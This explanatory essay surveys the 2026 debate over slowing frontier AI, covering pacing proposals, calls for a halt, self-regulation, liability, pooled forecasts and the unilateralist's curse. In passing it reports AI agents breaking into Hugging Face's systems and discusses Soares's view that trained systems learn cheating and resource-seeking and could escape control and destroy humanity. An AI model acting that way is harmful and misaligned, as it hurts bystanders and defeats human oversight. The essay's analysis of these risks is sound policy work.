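Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed the September essay within days. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, he said progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis, who had just moved from chief executive to chairman of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

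These leaders agreed that frontier AI should advance more slowly, but they had not agreed to any rule that would slow it, and they differed on who should have control. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases. Hassabis had proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Musk doubts that an official without deep technical knowledge can tell whether a model is safe to release, and would have competitors inspect one another's models for a week or two. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but insisted that a handful of organisations must not control it.

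### Who should set the pace, and who would gain

Dave Karpf's objection, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), starts from the same worry about commercial incentives. He accepts that Amodei means what he says and that a race for profit makes AI more dangerous, and concludes that the companies in the race are therefore the wrong ones to write the rules. In his reading, Amodei supports regulation only in forms that give Anthropic an advantage, such as making rivals adopt tests that it already runs, and the plan would be open to revision whenever it hindered the company. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf would prefer that existing agencies enforce the law and hold companies liable for harm.

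In his November essay, Amodei asks for binding law, says that regulation must not weaken existing liability, and warns against relying on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. This makes it harder to sustain the charge that he trusts the industry to regulate itself. It doesn't settle Karpf's deeper question of who should write that law. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes letting a citizens' assembly, independent of both the companies and national governments, decide the speed.

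David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, questioned the motive more bluntly. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that their companies hold a duopoly at the frontier, so they need neither permission nor a suspension of antitrust law. He added that they have selfish reasons to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to huge claims, and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably. If they refuse to slow down without their preferred regulations, Sacks said, people will know that the campaign was a bid to capture the regulators.

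The usual explanation for why companies don't slow down is competition. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that each week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. Even if they all believed that a slowdown would make everyone safer, none would want to go first. But competition is a weaker reason for a company with a comfortable lead, and Sacks says the two leading companies have themselves claimed that their lead is growing. If so, they could use some of that lead to work on safety without falling behind. Sacks tells the two companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence, but antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from making this kind of agreement to hold back a product.

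Smaller companies complain instead that pacing would keep the current leaders ahead. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by any other name", as Kalley Huang and Mike Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. Amodei partly supports this complaint when he writes that coordinated pacing would spare frontier developers from "sacrificing commercial advantage". Whether pacing would favour those developers depends on the rule. A cap on only the most capable models would let smaller companies catch up, whereas a costly test required of every developer would be easiest for the richest to afford.

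None of this bears on whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a warning that is true.

### The case for stopping

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argue against continuing AI development in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spent the decade after 2014 working on the technical problem of keeping an AI system faithful to human intentions as it becomes smarter than its makers. He had given up on that approach by the time the book came out.

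He explained why in an interview for Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026). Developers train AI systems on hundreds of millions of hard problems, and the systems absorb whatever tendencies help to solve them, which can include cheating and accumulating resources. They do not learn to follow instructions as such. A system much more capable than people could destroy them just because it needed the same resources, even if it did not hate them. Soares says today's systems are safe only because they would fail if they tried to wipe out humanity. Scientists normally learn from their failures, but once a system can succeed, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.

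If Soares is right, a more careful developer is not much better than a careless one. He compares company safety teams to alchemists who fit extractor fans in the laboratory. The fans protect the alchemists from fumes but do nothing to make the elixir of life work. His argument also doesn't depend on an exact probability. He says that if a bus is heading for a cliff, sensible passengers stop it before they debate the odds that a tree will catch it on the way down.

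Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so Soares proposes that the United States and China treat those chips like the material for nuclear weapons, with known locations and international monitoring. He thinks an agreement between the two countries would be enough to prevent any company or other state from continuing alone. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*, he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems and researchers to concentrate on specialised ones, such as those for cancer research or safer self-driving cars.

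Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit less and let other AI development continue. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, by which he means fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control. He argues that slowing down would not reduce the threat of extinction, because companies would reach the same point later. That follows only if the extra time would not help make the systems safe, and Amodei thinks it would. The ban would also need a limit that developers can recognise before they cross it, but companies often learn what a model can do only after training it.

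Other people want to stop now and perhaps continue later. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, would pause improvements to the algorithms behind frontier AI until security and alignment are ready. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, gives the reason for pausing early. If a company builds a very powerful model and only then holds it back, someone may steal the model, or the methods for making it, while the company is still checking whether it is safe. Lifland also wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume, but go as slowly as it could without losing.

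Lifland disagrees with Amodei mostly about time. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States is not many years ahead of China, so it could not get that time by slowing down on its own, which makes an international agreement almost necessary.

In a long reply on thezvi to the November essay, Mowshowitz questions Amodei about the promise to stop if safe development proved impossible. He finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build powerful AI safely, or of how the company would find out if it could not. The criticism is fair because the promise is useful only to the extent that Anthropic can recognise evidence that safe development is impossible.

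Even people who favour a global pause disagree about whether one company should stop while the rest carry on. The blogger Scott Alexander supports trying for a pause but expects the attempt to fail. If it does, he wants developers who take alignment seriously to still be at the frontier, and he thinks telling them all to quit would give up that fallback. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue. He also thinks researchers who resign and raise the alarm have an obvious effect on public opinion.

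### Why a halt might fail

The most common objection to slowing down is that others would continue. Senator John Cornyn said that developers are free to slow their own products but their competitors won't, "including our nation's adversaries". Statements from China partly support that view. The state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly, according to a Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE. Eric Xu of Huawei said Chinese developers may not be advanced enough to perceive the risks that American companies report, and should keep developing more powerful models.

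An agreement to slow down or stop would also be hard to verify. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's speed limit with the arms-control treaties that capped missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Soares proposes monitoring the chips, which inspectors can locate, but inspectors would still have to find out what each large collection of chips was doing.

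Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI advises on AI risk, think a treaty is out of reach for now. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they argue that the US Senate would not ratify one and that the technology to verify Chinese compliance doesn't exist yet. But they expect the two governments to seek an emergency deal after an AI disaster with a large death toll, and they want the tools to enforce it ready by then. Soares also notes that crises can produce international agreements quickly, but he thinks the first real disaster may be the last.

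The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-country race from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its outcomes, the leader pauses and the country behind speeds up to overtake it. That situation ends when the follower comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm, but not when its supply of chips is restricted. A model this simple can't predict what China will do, but if it is roughly right, Amodei's plan puts too much effort into export controls and too little into persuading China of the danger.

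Those who want a halt can also reply that if superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it, the United States would gain nothing by building it before China does. The prospect of China building it first is a reason to hurry only for people who think whoever builds it first has a good chance of surviving.

### The case for letting each company decide

On 15 September, Zuckerberg rejected the calls for a slowdown. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he thinks trust and alignment are becoming the most important ways AI products differ. He argues that nobody wants an agent that ignores what they ask, so a company that neglects alignment will lose its customers, and that it will also face heavy liability if its models cause harm. On this view, companies compete on safety and don't need to agree on a speed.

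His example was Meta's Muse model, which the company held back for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to wait too. "We just did it as part of our day-to-day work", he wrote. He also said that Meta commits most of its computing power to serving users, and recommended that other developers do the same instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, went further in a post quoted by Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*, calling that race one of the riskiest ways to lose control of powerful models. Meta's leaders and Amodei therefore agree that much of the danger lies in this race, but disagree about whether a company can be trusted to avoid it on its own.

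Jensen Huang of Nvidia regards safety as an engineering problem that the builders of AI can solve without new laws. In September he told an audience that companies don't have to choose between speed and safety, according to Mint. He said they should "run as fast as you can" and stop to get things right whenever a product seems out of control. In his view, laws on cybersecurity and damages already apply to these companies, and talk of doomsday shouldn't excuse anyone from them. He has also suggested that AI developers stress security threats because they plan to sell security products. Nvidia has a stake in the debate too, since a slowdown might leave its chips unsold.

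Letting each company decide has advantages. Each company knows more about its own models than a regulator or a rival does, and can respond in days. A common speed limit would hold back a careful developer as much as a careless one, and if the people who set it made a mistake, every company would be bound by it. Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down* also quotes an earlier warning from Zuckerberg that slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead.

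### What a company does not have to pay for

The weakness of the argument is that a company can lose much less than the world can. Suppose a precaution costs $5 billion and halves the risk of a disaster that would cause $100 trillion of damage. For the world as a whole, the precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 5 billion / (0.5 × 100 trillion), or 0.01%. But a company worth $1 trillion cannot pay more than $1 trillion in damages, so its owners' threshold is 5 billion / (0.5 × 1 trillion), or 1%. If the true risk is 0.2%, the precaution saves the world $100 billion on average but saves the owners only $1 billion, so on a purely commercial calculation the company would turn it down.

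For smaller harms, the two thresholds can coincide. A company that would have to pay the whole cost of a $10 billion cyberattack has a strong reason to prevent it. Liability therefore works better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes such as extinction, which would leave no court or claimant.

How much a company has to pay also depends on how the law defines liability. Under the American rules as Amodei describes them, AI companies are liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, so they owe no damages for accidents that happen despite such care. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that stricter European product-liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Stricter rules would make a company account for more of the accidents it might cause, but they could not raise the maximum it is able to pay. Amodei concludes that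 society needs regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him about much else, agrees.

Customers are an incomplete check for a similar reason. They notice when an agent fails to do what they asked, but the people it harms may be strangers to them. Hugging Face, for example, was a bystander in the way of OpenAI's agents, not a dissatisfied customer. An agent that pleased its user by breaking into someone else's computers would pass the market test Zuckerberg describes, unless the victim could sue.

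The Muse delay shows that a company will sometimes wait without being forced to. But it was a delay of several months to one product, at a company that was not leading the race. It is little evidence of whether the leader would give up a decisive advantage because of a risk that would fall mainly on other people.

### A different reason not to rely on slowing down

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) also doubt that slowing the frontier should be the main defence, but not because they trust the market. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call advanced AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations have to adapt before a new capability changes the world, and that this limits the speed of change more than progress in the models does. A year and a half earlier, two of them made a related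 argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a separate species.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Many people who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases overlook the trials, while those who point to them often treat them as a fixed obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to speed up testing while keeping it safe. They think many AI chief executives, and surprisingly some of the industry's fiercest critics, mistakenly treat capability as the only thing that matters.

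They propose reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, making one company's model safe, or slowing one company down, gives no protection against a model that somebody else has trained badly or misused. Spending money to find and repair weaknesses in software helps protect against all such models. They accept that slowing change can give society valuable time, so they do not fully agree with Zuckerberg, and unlike Huang they want substantial public action.

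Kapoor and colleagues also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. Most tests use tasks with easily verified answers. AI has improved rapidly at those, but the team sees a growing gap between its performance on them and on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is direct evidence that companies cannot yet leave all AI research to their models, though the test covered only particular models and the team plans to repeat it as new ones appear.

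Slow institutions offer less protection against an AI system that acts without permission. A hospital can take years to adopt a new tool, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to be adopted first. Kapoor and colleagues can answer that resilience is meant to handle such attacks. That answer works if defenders can strengthen their systems faster than attackers improve, and if society can recover from the attacks that succeed.

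### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement stems from different views of how soon AI could take over the work of improving itself, and how much that would speed up progress. Amodei and Christiano think this could happen very soon. If the gap that Kapoor and colleagues report persists, there is more time than either of them fears, and less need for an emergency stop.

People who expect rapid self-improvement disagree about how long it would take to make the resulting systems safe. Amodei hopes one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk, Lifland expects the work to take many years, and Soares has abandoned the attempt. Their answers depend on whether lessons from systems too weak to destroy humanity will still hold for systems strong enough to do so. This is unusually hard to forecast because nobody can observe the stronger systems until the danger is already real.

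It is uncertain whether China's government would accept a limit and whether inspectors could confirm that it was keeping to one. Progress on verification would strengthen the case for both pacing and a halt, while clear proof of Chinese cheating would weaken it.

The case for letting each company decide depends on AI causing several expensive but survivable disasters before it can cause an unsurvivable one. Companies would then have time to learn caution from lawsuits and lost customers. They would not have that time if the first disaster large enough to change their behaviour were also one from which nobody recovers.

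## The case for relying on pooled forecasts and the case against

The factual disagreements between Amodei, Soares and Zuckerberg are mostly about the future. A project leader who has to act before they are resolved can rely on their own forecast, an adviser's, or one pooled from many people. Supporters of pooling think the combined forecast deserves more weight than any one person's opinion, including the leader's. Critics reply that forecasts of an unprecedented event are guesses, and that their average is still a guess.

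### Keeping score

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, became interested in scoring forecasts during an argument about the Soviet Union in 1984. As he recalls in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, liberals feared that President Reagan would push the Soviets into a harder line, and conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Gorbachev's reforms surprised both sides, but each soon had an explanation in which it had been right all along.

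Vague language makes it easy for forecasters to avoid admitting they were wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that someone who says an outcome "might happen" could mean a probability of 10% or 90%. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster can say that it nearly did, or that it still will.

In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to events that will soon be settled, and the organisers score their forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Experts often do badly. In Tetlock's early studies, when experts said they were 85% confident, they were right about 65% to 70% of the time. He still sees a role for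 experts, but he trusts them more to suggest good questions than to answer them.

Scores also show whose forecasts deserve more weight in a pool. Tetlock's team, which won a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, gave extra weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, then pushed the weighted average further from 50%. Tetlock explains that last step by imagining five advisers who each see a 70% chance that Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound. If each relies on different evidence, together they know more than any one of them does, so the pooled figure should be higher than 70%. His team's method would raise it to roughly 85%, which is what squaring the odds gives (7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9).

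But if all five advisers have read the same report, the answer is still 70%. The mistake could be much worse for a rare catastrophe, because squaring the odds turns five estimates of 1% into about 0.01%.

Tetlock and colleagues expect tournaments to make people in polarised debates more careful about their claims, and to bring their estimates closer together once the evidence clearly favours one side. Tetlock is more cautious about using the forecasts to make decisions. When his interviewer asked whether superforecasters could say how a US election would affect the risk of war with Iran, he doubted that their methods were "ready for prime-time applications". He wanted a larger effort first, with a dedicated and politically diverse group of good forecasters.

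### Letting markets settle the facts

The economist Robin Hanson would go further and let betting markets choose policies. In his short manifesto *Futarchy*, he proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, such as GDP adjusted for health, leisure and inequality. Speculators would then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure. If market prices clearly implied that a policy would raise expected welfare, it would become law.

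Hanson says on the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy currently combines people's values and their information, and he would replace only the way it handles information. In the inequality for deciding on a precaution, voters would decide how much a loss, L, matters to them, and traders would estimate its probability, p, and the share of the risk that the precaution removes, r.

Hanson trusts markets because they pay people to correct mistakes. A committee can ignore an outsider who thinks it is biased, but a trader who spots a bias in a market price can profit by betting against it, which also moves the price. Uninformed traders lose money and eventually stop. If this works, a market could correct even an error that most experts share, provided that someone with money notices the error and expects to profit from correcting it.

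Hanson suggests comparing policies with bets that are cancelled if a condition isn't met. Suppose a government is considering a waiting period for new AI models. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if AI causes a $100 billion disaster within five years. One set is refunded if the government rejects the rule, and the other is refunded if it adopts the rule. If the first trades at 6 cents and the second at 10 cents, the prices imply a 6% risk with the rule and a 10% risk without it. That would make p 10% and r 40%, unless the prices differ because governments adopt such rules in different circumstances from those in which they reject them.

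Hanson (2013), in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, works through 33 design issues and accepts that markets misprice long shots when trading costs are high. This is a serious limitation here because most people consider an AI catastrophe a long shot.

### No precedent, no theory, no track record

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that slowing the frontier should be the main defence against AI risk, and they also doubt the risk estimates behind that proposal. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, considers three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or a record of good forecasts.

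No past event resembles losing control of a superintelligence, so forecasters cannot estimate the odds from past cases, as car insurers do with accidents involving similar drivers. Nobody has observed a very large asteroid impact either, but scientists can estimate the odds from thousands of small impacts and a physical model. No comparable model exists for the risk from AI, which depends on technological progress and on how people govern the technology. Forecasters must therefore rely on judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%.

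A good track record doesn't solve the problem, because skill at predicting elections is no reason to believe somebody's forecast of an alien landing. Scores are also a poor way to detect forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the two answered different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% confident that the first would have the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about 100 million.

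Those figures are so large partly because luck with the questions outweighs the difference in skill. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. That is still many rare events to ask about, and a good score on them wouldn't prove skill at forecasting extinction.

Pooling forecasts doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect they share one. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with a movement that worries about extinction. Both would push estimates up. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible biases in the other direction because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want governments to restrict people's freedom. But a project leader has to consider those biases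 too, because an estimate that is too low could do more harm than one that is too high.

They object only to using forecasts in public policy and say that forecasts may help companies. Part of their argument does apply only to governments, which owe citizens an explanation for costly restrictions. But a forecast with no evidence behind it is no more accurate when a company uses it than when a government does.

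Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that people who reject probabilities still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much.

Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Both would be alarmed by an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person would raise theirs only to 10.2%, because they already consider the attack 80% likely.

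The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of ending up with an estimate of one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000. But the slip supports Hickman's case for giving numbers, since nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had just called the risk negligible.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts numerical risk estimates but objects to relying on a single number. Suppose you have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three, but depending on the hidden faces, it could be from one in six to four in six. Similarly, an expert who says 25% may have strong evidence on both sides or almost none on either. Lohn would also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. A leader may not learn from the answers whether the risk is above 1%, but would learn whether more research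 could change the estimate.

### Too much calm

People who are more worried about AI often make the opposite complaint, that pools of generalists underestimate the danger. In a passage Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, recalls that many of the other superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, even among the experts. One participant thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causality, but softened that view after McCluskey pointed to existing research.

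Forecasters who expect the future to resemble the past usually score well, because most alarming predictions don't come true. They do badly when a long trend breaks, which is what the worried forecasters expect to happen. The median superforecaster in the tournament put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. If that is too low, relying on it would reinforce the mistake of a leader who already believes 0.4%.

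Disbelief in AI progress can't be the whole explanation, though. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, would exist by 2070, their median estimate rose only to 1%. Most of them evidently also doubted that such a system would kill everyone. The worried camp may have lacked knowledge too. Another participant, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, said most of that camp had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

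The organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, concede part of this point in a post written with Hadshar, saying there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to AI or to long-range questions.

### Forecasting only what can be checked

One compromise is to pool forecasts only on questions that will be settled soon, and use the results to inform long-range judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's performance and economic effects because forecasters can build a track record on them. Tetlock's tournaments for the intelligence agencies mostly asked about events within a year.

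*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes clusters of early-warning questions. Each question should be closely related to the long-run danger but only weakly related to the others, so that forecasters don't count the same evidence twice. Experts also estimate a likelihood ratio for each warning sign, which is how many times likelier the sign is if the world is heading for the danger than if it isn't. Tetlock showed his audience an example about whether autonomous robots would be widespread in war by 2025. A robot completing an army navigation course by 2020 had a ratio of 2.5, and an unmanned aircraft beating a human pilot in a simulated dogfight had a ratio of 2.

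Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives the new odds. If warning signs for an AI catastrophe had the same ratios, the first would raise a leader's estimate from 0.4% to just under 1%. The second, if independent of the first, would raise it to almost 2%, above the 1% threshold in the worked example. Modest evidence could therefore change a decision without anyone forecasting the catastrophe directly.

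*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find useful forecasting questions by asking experts to draw simplified networks of questions. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining probability forecasts with scenarios, the detailed stories about possible futures that planners already use. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners choose in advance which signs will trigger a reassessment, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects without help.

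The questions that are easiest to settle may not be the most relevant. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The two agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. The likelihood ratios also rest on expert opinion. A tournament can score whether the robot finishes the course, but not whether finishing it multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by 2.5, so a bias the experts share could return when they set the ratios.

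### What would count for or against each view

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tetlock and colleagues: keep score and combine | Forecasters with good records stay accurate on AI, and opponents' estimates converge as results arrive | Good records elsewhere don't carry over, or losers keep their views |
| Hanson: let markets decide | Prices correct errors that most experts share | Prices repeat the experts' errors, or traders can't profit from correcting them |
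| Narayanan and Kapoor: don't base policy on extinction estimates | Estimates stay far apart and respond little to evidence, while forecasts of milestones improve | Estimates converge because of evidence that outsiders can check |
| McCluskey: generalists are too calm | Generalists underestimate AI progress, and people with technical knowledge do better | Technical knowledge makes no difference, or specialists overestimate progress |
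| Karger and colleagues: use near-term questions | People revise their long-range estimates when the early signs appear or fail to appear | The signs settle nothing, or people ignore them |

### Four requirements for correcting a leader

The leader in the earlier example believes the risk is 0.4% when it is really 3%, and the threshold is 1%. To correct the leader's choice, a pooled forecast must be less biased than the leader, but it doesn't have to be accurate. A forecast of 1.5% would be enough because it is above the threshold. A pool that shares the leader's assumptions may be no better than the leader's own estimate.

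Someone must also be able to score the forecast, or at least to score the same people on questions similar enough that their record indicates how accurate they are likely to be on this one. Otherwise the leader can see that the pool disagrees but can't tell which side is more likely to be wrong.

Even a forecast with a good record still has to persuade people. Karger and colleagues warn that probabilities alone persuade few people, who want to know what the numbers mean. Alexander, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, lowered his estimate to 20–25% after seeing the tournament's much lower figures. He would have felt more pressure to defer if the sceptics' arguments, as McCluskey reported them, had impressed him. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the tournament's specialists nor its superforecasters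 materially changed the other side's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

Finally, somebody with authority over the system must see the forecast in time, and it must bear on the choice they face. A leader can't tell from an estimate of p how much of the risk a precaution would remove. Sarma and colleagues suggest that this is one reason decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts, and they recommend asking how the outlook would change under each available option.

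## Does the least worried developer set the risk for everyone?

Correcting one project leader's risk estimate may not make anyone safer if a less worried leader elsewhere takes the step the first refused. Each frontier developer can train a powerful system without asking the others, so the least worried leader might decide whether one gets trained.

### One mistaken optimist is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. In the unilateralist's curse, several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and all of them want what is best for the group but rely on their own judgement. If the step is harmful, most of them will probably realise it, but the harm happens if even one does not. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits into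 Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose five developers could each release the same AI system, and releasing it would leave the world worse off, with a true value of −1. Nobody knows this value. Each developer's estimate equals −1 plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of estimates fall between −2 and 0. A developer releases the system if its estimate is positive.

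One developer alone makes that mistake 16% of the time. All five avoid it only 42% of the time (0.84 multiplied by itself five times), so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time. If N developers each err with probability p, the chance of a harmful release is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With ten developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead reaches 82%. If five developers all followed the average of their estimates instead of each following their own, most of the error would cancel out and they would go ahead only 1.3% of the time.

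The most favourable estimate decides what happens, and the highest of five estimates is usually too high, even when nobody is selfish or biased. In the example, the highest averages about +0.16. The curse is much weaker when the harm is large compared with the disagreement. If the true value were −3, the chance that any of the five went ahead would be below 1%. AI is a bad case because estimates of its risk differ so widely.

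### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. The developers could start by sharing their data and reasoning, but that is sometimes slow, and it is dangerous when the information could do harm. People also often still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

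A developer can correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision makes a difference only if all the others have decided against going ahead, and their refusal is evidence that its own estimate is too high. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think the item is worth for a similar reason. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a developer's estimate should be before it goes ahead, assuming that good and bad steps are equally common. The estimate should be above 0.54 if there are two developers and above 1 if there are four. If all five in the example required an estimate above 1, the chance of the harmful release would fall from 58% to 11%. There would still be a 97% chance of a release truly worth +1 going ahead, because only one developer has to estimate its value at more than 1.

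Developers could also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". They could obey existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote among those able to act. If no vote is possible, each could go ahead only if it believes most of the others would approve. A majority vote would let the harmful release through 3% of the time. Even an arbitrary rule, such as leaving the decision to the tallest person, would bring the chance of release back down to 16%.

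*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse affects only people who ignore what others' inaction implies. But if everyone holds back for that reason, their inaction no longer shows what they think, and each person has only their own judgement to go on. In the stable outcome, people act on a favourable impression only some of the time. In the post's example, fifteen people have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and each acts on a favourable one about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, they would take a harmful step about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they always acted on a favourable impression. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

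Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often make it unnecessary for individuals to reason well. A chemist who puts forward a doubtful malaria drug does little harm, because the drug then goes through years of tests designed to catch side effects. In *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (2016), he expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, under-regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI fits all three descriptions.

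People who acted alone seem to have a good historical record. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents and visionaries often brought about progress that their contemporaries would have stopped, and a forum critique, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on this point. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among the officials with access to the papers. But that record is weak reassurance about extinction, because nobody would have survived an extinction to record it.

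### When one developer can block a good step

The same mathematics applies in reverse when any member of a group can stop the others. Suppose a release would truly be worth +1, perhaps because the system would speed up medical research, and all five developers must consent. 58% of the time, at least one of them will wrongly think the release harmful and block it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution.

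Giving every developer a veto over its rivals' models would therefore reduce harmful releases but also block too many good ones. In these examples, a majority vote errs only 3% of the time, whether the release is harmful or good. But a voluntary slowdown that works only if everyone joins has the same weakness as a veto. If slowing down is truly worth +1 and the five developers judge it separately, all of them join only 42% of the time. A developer can block the slowdown through an honest mistake, without being reckless or greedy.

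### Shared errors and private gains

Real developers hire one another's staff, so their errors are probably less independent than those of the five developers in the example. The table keeps the true value at −1 and each developer's standard deviation at 1, and varies only the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation between errors | At least one of the five goes ahead | The average of the five is positive |
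|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 58% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 10% |
| 1 (identical) | 16% | 16% |

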